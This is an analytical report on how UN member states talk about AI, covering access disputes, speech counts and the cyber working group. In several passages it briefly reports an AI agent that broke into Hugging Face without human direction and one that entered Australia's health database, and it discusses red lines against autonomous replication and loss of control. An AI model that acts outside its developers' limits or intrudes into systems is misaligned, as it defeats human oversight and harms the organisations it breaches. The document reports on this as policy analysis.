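China objects mainly to countries being denied access to AI. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council in December 2024 that AI was not a pie for a small group to divide, and condemned "small circles targeting certain countries" (China Daily, 2024). KBC's *Chinese envoy urges balance between tech development and security* reports his stronger claim that such man-made divisions would damage international peace more than the technology's own risks.

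In September 2026 Fu added the principle that every state may choose AI technologies, products and services according to its own needs and the laws of the market. He considered forcing countries to take sides especially harmful to small and medium-sized ones, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

The United States, Fu's obvious target, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Fu's claim that incompatible systems are a security hazard has some merit, since two governments that cannot read each other's warnings may misjudge an accident. But when systems are shared, a single fault can affect everyone who uses them. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, while China, where few organisations used the product, was largely unaffected. Fu judges divisions to be a greater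 danger than the technology's own risks, but nobody has found a way to measure this.

China also sells AI, so a right to choose suppliers protects Chinese sellers as much as it protects governments that face American pressure to refuse Chinese systems they want. China courts these customers at the UN, where in 2025 it promised developing countries 200 training programmes. With Zambia it chairs a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building, and more than 120 representatives attended the group's meeting in May 2026, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026). Fu told that meeting how much AI mattered for the UN's development goals (*Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, 2026).

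Poor states may well benefit from this, but their concerns differ from China's. Lifting all US restrictions would resolve most of China's grievance, while Malawi would still have to buy its AI abroad. Somalia's concern about who controls the data applies equally to data centres in China and the United States.

Michael Kratsios told the Council in 2025 that the United States would export complete AI packages to help allies and trade partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems with secure American technology". A country that buys one may own the buildings and still rely on American companies for chips, models and updates. Competition between the United States and China as suppliers gives buyers some bargaining power. Models that anyone can download, which Fu also encouraged, add to that power, because a supplier cannot take back a copy that a ministry already runs on its own computers.

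### When a safeguard looks like a denial

Governments that fear misuse or loss of control usually want restrictions, such as limits on who may use a dangerous model or buy the chips to build one. Countries without an AI industry can see these measures as one more barrier. India told the Council in 2025 that states should avoid stigmatising technologies and must not restrict access for development. Indonesia said that global governance must not limit access to AI. Bulgaria, speaking at the same resumed meeting, called it vital to preserve a technological edge over those who use AI for malign purposes. Preserving such an edge means excluding other states, and Pakistan had already told the Council that attempts to monopolise strategic advantage would fail.

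The OEWG had a similar argument over commercial hacking tools, which companies sell to police forces and intelligence services. Persi Paoli and colleagues list the United Kingdom, France, Australia and Ghana as supporters of stronger language. Brazil, Iran and Russia resisted wording that might create new obligations or restrict developing countries' lawful access. In the Final Report, states recorded both the danger of malicious use and the need not to limit developing countries' access for lawful purposes, but did not say how a seller should distinguish malicious from lawful use.

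How sharp the conflict is depends on what a government means by access.

| What governments ask for | Who asked | Conflict with limits on dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| A say in the rules | Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sierra Leone | little, though agreement may take longer |
| Computing power | Maldives | real, if states control the sale of chips |
| Unrestricted civilian use | India | real, where one model has civilian and harmful uses |
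| Free choice of supplier | China | real, if controls single out a country's companies |

In one speech, Morocco suggested that the Security Council treat terrorists' access to AI much as resolution 1540 treats their access to weapons of mass destruction, and asked for equitable transfer of technology. The 1968 nuclear non-proliferation treaty rests on a comparable bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and kept a right to peaceful nuclear energy.

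The bargain would be harder to enforce for AI because anyone with a copy of a model can duplicate it, while nuclear inspectors have fuel rods they can count. Ukraine's foreign minister told the Council that AI has no physical borders and that controlling its spread is extremely hard. Chips are easier for governments to control because they are physical objects that few companies make. But computing power is also what poor countries most lack, so chip controls aimed at a rival can harm them too.

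Yoshua Bengio's call for licences for frontier AI raises a similar problem. Large companies can afford licences more easily than newcomers, so licensing might increase the concentration of power that, as Xinhua reported, he also warned the Council about. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford who briefed the Council in 2025, suggested widening access in a way that avoids some of this problem, through research into smaller models that need less data and computing power, and through shared public infrastructure.

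### Poor countries as targets

Poor states are often the most exposed to misuse of AI, which is a good reply to governments that treat every safeguard as a denial of access. Having no AI does not protect a state when someone else uses AI against it. Bangladesh told the Council that online disinformation spreads fast in such a densely populated country and has serious consequences offline, especially when it comes from abroad. Trinidad and Tobago said that the dangers of military AI are greater for small islands, which rely on other states obeying the law. Ghana's support for stronger language on hacking tools fits this view.

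The reply does not refute the access argument, because limits help Bangladesh only if they bind its potential attackers. Even then, it needs its own means of detecting the attacks that get through. The demands for limits and for access conflict only when the same restriction keeps a tool from both attackers and defenders.

A few governments outside the main AI powers have also warned about losing control of AI. Guatemala gave the clearest warning. In September 2025, ten months before the breach at Hugging Face, its foreign minister said that the Council could consider red lines for AI development, such as recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), autonomous replication (AI that copies itself without human help) and assistance in creating weapons of mass destruction. The first two need no human attacker. Belarus, which the UN classes as an economy in transition, quoted its president's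 warning that self-teaching AI could doom humankind if it got out of control. In the same speech, Belarus accused the West of drawing a silicon curtain, so a government can fear both being denied AI and losing control of it.

Ecuador also mentioned frontier AI, but it feared geopolitical competition and an arms race. Many other speakers called for human control, usually over weapons.

Guatemala's red lines would restrict a handful of laboratories in other countries and take nothing away from a hospital or ministry at home. That makes them easy for a developing country to support, but it cannot impose them through its own laws. Australia had the same difficulty with the American agent that entered its health database, even though Australia is rich and a close ally of the United States. For a country with less influence in Washington or Beijing, a say in international rules may be the only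 way to affect how those laboratories work.

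## What the counts show and what explains the shift

Governments mention AI at the UN far more often than they did four years ago. At the General Assembly's general debate, national leaders and ministers set out their countries' priorities. Closing the 2026 debate on 28 September, Assembly president Khalilur Rahman said that 128 of the 194 speakers had raised AI, compared with only five delegations four years earlier. More had raised AI than climate change or human rights, according to Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026), which carries a UN News report.

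Global Issues does not define what counted as raising AI, but other records make the low starting point believable. In 2022, 190 member states spoke, but Digital Watch's summary of what they said on digital subjects, *UNGA 77 in brief* (2022), hardly mentions AI. The Philippines wanted legal rules to prevent AI's use as a weapon, and Rwanda saw potential in it for peacebuilding and counter-terrorism. A third speaker, quoted in Digital Watch's *77th Session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 77)* (2022), described a widening gap between countries that had entered the era of AI and those held back by poverty. A rise from about one speaker in forty to two in three is too large to come from miscounting.

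AI came up in 39 speeches in September 2023, about a fifth of the total, according to a separate count in Digital Watch's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78* (2023). The number of speakers who raised digital subjects of any kind hardly grew, from 91 countries and the European Union in 2022 to 94 speakers in 2023, including the EU, the Holy See and the Secretary-General. If Digital Watch applied the same rule in both years, most of the governments that took up AI in 2023 probably switched to it from other digital subjects.

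AI was still not a leading subject in 2023. The UN's communications department used software to analyse the speeches of 178 leaders and ministers, and climate, development and peace ranked highest (UN News' *AI reveals world's top 3 universal concerns*).

### What speakers mean when they mention AI

A state can mention AI without expressing fear of it. Digital Watch's *78th Session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 78)* (2023) sorts the 2023 speeches by theme. Andorra, Zambia and Turkmenistan said that AI could improve living conditions, and Sweden hoped it would speed up progress on the UN's development goals. Indonesia, Morocco and Singapore wanted fair access to AI. About a dozen speakers linked AI to weapons, war or other security matters. Digital Watch listed only four speakers under the heading "Existential threat?": the United Kingdom, Israel, Malta, and St Vincent and the Grenadines.

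Even that short list is open to dispute. Malta told the Assembly that it can seem as if "society has lost control" of technology, and that generative AI makes this seem truer than ever. *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, a collection of extracts on the web forum LessWrong, cites the same speech as an example of a government "completely dismissive" of the danger. Malta also said that AI could benefit society if leaders took the right decisions, so it may have described a common impression in order to answer it. A search for "lost control" would still count Malta among the states that expressed fear.

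Haiti's 2025 speech is a plainer case. Transitional leader Anthony Franck Laurent Saint Cyr said that technological advances such as AI must serve peace, development and human dignity, according to Reaching Critical Will (2025). The threat he described was the gunfire that kills Haitians every day. In a count of speeches that mention AI, his counts as much as one that warns about machines escaping control.

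Counting words within a single meeting can instead understate states' concern. Digital Watch's software found "AI" 377 times and "risk" 10 times in the 19 speeches of the Security Council's December 2024 debate, according to its page *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). The low count for "risk" does not show that the Council was unworried, because speakers can describe a danger without using that word, and they were bound to repeat the name of the topic. The same page lists the two-hour meeting as lasting 7,914 minutes, apparently a figure in seconds with the wrong label.

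### How UNIDIR ranked the cyber threats

For the cyber talks, Persi Paoli and colleagues ranked nine themes by how often states raised them in each of the second OEWG's four cycles. The themes were AI, other emerging technologies, critical infrastructure, ransomware, malware and attack techniques, supply-chain weaknesses, information manipulation, non-state actors, and harm to victims and humanitarian work. The researchers matched states' interventions against a set of keywords for each theme, but their method note does not list the keywords.

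A ranking shows the order of the themes but not the distance between them. The share of interventions that mention AI could fall from 30 per cent in one cycle to 25 per cent in the next, and AI could still climb the ranking if other themes fell further. The dictionaries also separate themes that speakers do not. A delegate who warned of "new and emerging technologies" with AI in mind would presumably count under the emerging technologies theme, not under AI.

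The chapter's written account helps in interpreting the rankings. It describes ransomware as the threat states emphasised most consistently, and critical infrastructure as one of the subjects around which they organised the others. Delegates gradually stopped treating AI as a separate concern and described it as worsening other threats. A statement about AI-assisted ransomware would match both the AI and ransomware dictionaries, so mentions of AI can increase even while delegates regard it as secondary.

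According to Dominioni and Persi Paoli's *Introduction* (2026), UNIDIR's research team worked with more than two million words from 105 meetings, combined manual reading with software that included ChatGPT, and checked the results against the sources. They warn that they may have missed remarks made outside the relevant agenda item. A state that raised AI during the debate on capacity-building might not appear in the ranking of threats.

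Any count taken from the talks also depends on what the chair, Gafoor, asked about and which states spoke. Gafoor sent delegations guiding questions before each session, so a theme could come up more often because he had asked about it. Dominioni and Persi Paoli's *Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions* (2026) reports that 77 states spoke in the first session and 88 in the last, with a notable increase among African states. A theme that mattered to the new speakers would come up more often even if no government had changed its mind.

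The same chapter measures which topics spread beyond their own agenda item, counting those that reached a relative prominence of at least 40 per cent under three or more of the six items. Three topics qualified: capacity-building, the role of non-governmental participants, and the protection of critical infrastructure. AI was not among them, either because it fell short of the threshold or because it was not tested.

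### What scholars have measured

The most detailed scholarly count covers only China. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026), in *Framing AI at the UN*, collected 794 documents containing Chinese diplomats' UN speeches from 2024 and 2025, in the original Chinese. They labelled passages with seven themes and counted how often two labels fell on the same passage. AI accounted for 322 of the 8,451 labels, just under 4 per cent.

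| Theme that shared a passage with AI | Share of all AI overlaps, rounded | Number of overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 40% | 165 |
| Governance | 29% | 121 |
| Security | 13% | 54 |
| Society | 9% | 36 |
| Economy | 7% | 29 |
| Hegemony and the West | 2% | 7 |

China's diplomats often talk about security, which accounts for almost a quarter of all the labels, but they seldom connect it with AI. This fits China's conduct elsewhere, such as its offers of training to developing countries. It also suggests that selected quotations from Security Council debates, where every speaker must address security, give a lopsided picture of what China usually says about AI.

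The figure for hegemony is less reliable. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło conclude that China mostly keeps AI out of its language about great-power rivalry, and adding references to the United States raised the overlaps only from seven to eight. But they also quote Chinese speeches that condemn "small circles", technological decoupling and rules imposed by a few countries, and read these as criticism of the West. Diplomats use such phrases because they name nobody, so a method that looks for explicit references to a rival will miss much of the rivalry.

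*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026) examines 35 speeches, press releases and statements by African governments and the African Union, together with AI strategies from thirteen countries and the Union. It distinguishes governments that stress ethics and regulation from those that combine development ambitions with substantial attention to governance. The collection covers only occasions where AI was the central subject, so it can show how governments talk about AI but not how much AI matters to them.

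Large collections of General Assembly speeches cover decades, but analyses of them can miss new subjects. *Mining United Nations General Assembly Debates* (2024) identifies topics in speeches from 1946 to 2023. *Topology Analysis of International Networks Based on Debates in the United Nations* (2017) explains that scholars value this material because leaders use the debate to present their own position on whatever they think important. Before its analysis, the 2017 paper removed words that were rare across the collection and reduced the rest to their stems. This suits the study of long-running issues but could erase a new subject, which is rare when it first appears. Counting single words would also mix artificial intelligence with the intelligence that spies collect.

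Scholars use different methods to measure political frames, and those methods remain contested, according to *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence*, Zhumadilov's conference abstract about national strategies.

Whichever method researchers use, they are measuring what governments chose to say in public. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* acknowledges this about its own material and does not treat it as evidence of what governments do. Budgets and instructions to delegates can reveal more, as Russia's instructions did at the Geneva review conference on autonomous weapons. Britain's spending on a public institute that tests AI models is better evidence of its concern than another paragraph in a speech would be.

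### Explanations and dates

New AI products may explain the rise in 2023. The general debate of 2022 ended on 26 September, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later. By March 2023 delegates were discussing language models in the cyber talks. The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July, and the 39 speeches followed in September. These forums have different chairs, rules and subjects, so a common outside cause is likely. Digital Watch attributes the rise mainly to ChatGPT, and Dominioni and Persi Paoli list the spread of language models among the events that made the cyber debates more concrete.

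The release of ChatGPT cannot explain the whole shift. Governments had already been discussing autonomous weapons for nearly a decade, and the chatbot's popularity does not determine whether a minister worries about fraud, unemployment or dependence on foreign companies.

**Rivalry between major powers.** The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, less than two months before ChatGPT was released, so dates alone cannot separate their effects. The speeches are better evidence. In 2023 the EU told the Assembly that AI, particularly in a military context, had become an area of geopolitical competition, but most speakers who raised AI talked about benefits, access or rules.

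In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) use 25 public statements to study a related process inside the United States, in which a technology is presented as a security issue that justifies exceptional treatment. At the UN, the United States has not consistently presented AI this way. It convened the Council's debate in December 2024 but resisted international rules in 2025 and 2026, although its rivalry with China continued. Rivalry therefore explains which states oppose common rules better than it explains why so many governments mention AI.

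The government holding the Security Council's monthly presidency can put a subject on the agenda and choose outside speakers. The British meeting in 2023 and the American one in 2024 each heard two experts, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But Britain, France and the United States, all permanent members, each held the presidency several times between 2017 and 2022 without calling a formal meeting on AI. The presidency therefore explains when the Council met on AI and who spoke, but not why presidents began to want such meetings.

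Sponsors also choose how to frame a text. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a US-sponsored resolution on AI without a vote. Its timing fits a general surge of interest in AI, but the United States chose to frame it around sustainable development, with a title that began "Seizing the opportunities".

In May 2023 hundreds of technology leaders and scientists warned of a risk of extinction from AI. Two months later Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the Security Council that AI posed potential threats to international peace, security and global stability, as Quartz's *AI is on the world's mind* reports. The order of events and the vocabulary states used suggest that these experts had some influence. That September, a British speech named "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives" as the main risks of frontier AI. "Misalignment" is a researchers' term that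 a government is unlikely to have arrived at without them.

Few other governments followed. Nigeria's communications minister, Olatunbosun Tijani, told an audience at the time that the biggest issue for countries like his was whether they would get to use AI on equal terms with the West. Advocates also depended on the sponsors who invited them. The advocates' influence is clearer in what a few governments said than in the number of speeches.

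The second OEWG's mandate cannot explain why AI entered its debates in earnest only in 2023, because the mandate stayed the same from 2021 to 2025. Differences between mandates may, however, explain why two forums discuss the same subject differently at the same time.

The breach at Hugging Face in July 2026 came too late to cause the earlier rise. It may have added to the 128 speeches, but the counts cover only 2022, 2023 and 2026, so they don't show how much of the increase came before that summer.

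### Two forums in one summer

When the cyber plenary discussed threats on 20 and 21 July 2026, speakers described AI as a force multiplier for attackers. UNIDIR cites France among the delegations that made this argument. On 23 September, France's foreign minister chaired a Security Council meeting that discussed the loss of control over AI. The same government therefore emphasised different dangers about two months apart.

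Timing could explain this. The breach ended on 13 July, so even a government that learned of it immediately had only a week to prepare for the plenary. By 7 September, when the British minister for AI spoke to Parliament, such cases were on the public record. The Scientific Panel did not publish its analysis until 21 September.

A quick announcement in July might have changed few statements. Early news that someone had broken into a software platform would have sounded like an ordinary cyberattack, the kind of event that the July plenary existed to discuss. Delegates could not have seen it as anything else until they learned from later analysis that no person had directed the individual steps.

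But timing is not the whole explanation, because governments used different language in different forums before any such incident. Two governments spoke about AI in the general debate of September 2023 and again at the sixth session of the cyber working group, from 11 to 15 December. France's two appearances in 2026 are included for comparison.

| Government | In a general political forum | In the cyber forum |
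|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2023 | misuse, accidents and AI that conflicts with human aims | flaws in AI systems that attackers could exploit |
| Israel, 2023 | self-taught machines that might one day control people | AI as a help in detecting and answering attacks |
| France, 2026 | models that act outside their developers' limits | AI as a force multiplier for attackers |

Persi Paoli and colleagues cite the December statements as examples, so Britain and Israel may have said more. Even so, both governments warned of losing control without an incident to prompt them, and each raised a more practical concern in the cyber talks.

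The rules of the cyber forum do not clearly forbid the wider subject. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign company's computers has caused a cyber incident by any definition, and such an incident fits the Global Mechanism at least as well as the Security Council. The mandate probably limited discussion more through habit than by prohibition. Delegates build on what their predecessors agreed, and the text they inherited from 2025 attributed the danger to the users of a neutral technology. Dominioni and Persi Paoli found that states spent the early sessions of the second OEWG largely reaffirming previous work, and the July plenary, as the first of a new body, may have followed the same pattern. Some delegations also asked the new body not to repeat discussions of AI governance under way elsewhere.

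The effect of a speaker's rank is harder to separate from that of the forum. A prime minister in the general debate can speculate about the future of humanity, while an official in a cyber meeting has to comment on norms, contact points and software flaws. Rank alone does not seem to explain which threats speakers raise. Presidents and prime ministers attended the Security Council meeting that South Korea convened in September 2025, according to the UN transcript. Guatemala and Belarus warned there about losing control of AI itself, but most calls for human control still concerned weapons.

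The forum and its usual practices therefore better explain the difference between the cyber talks and the Council, while the incidents better explain the change in the Council between 2025 and 2026. Comparing the two Council years probably overstates how far governments had moved, because speakers tend to address the topic they are given. South Korea had asked its guests about AI and peace in general, while France invited them to discuss the safety of frontier AI. Barrot says he chose that topic because of the summer's incidents.
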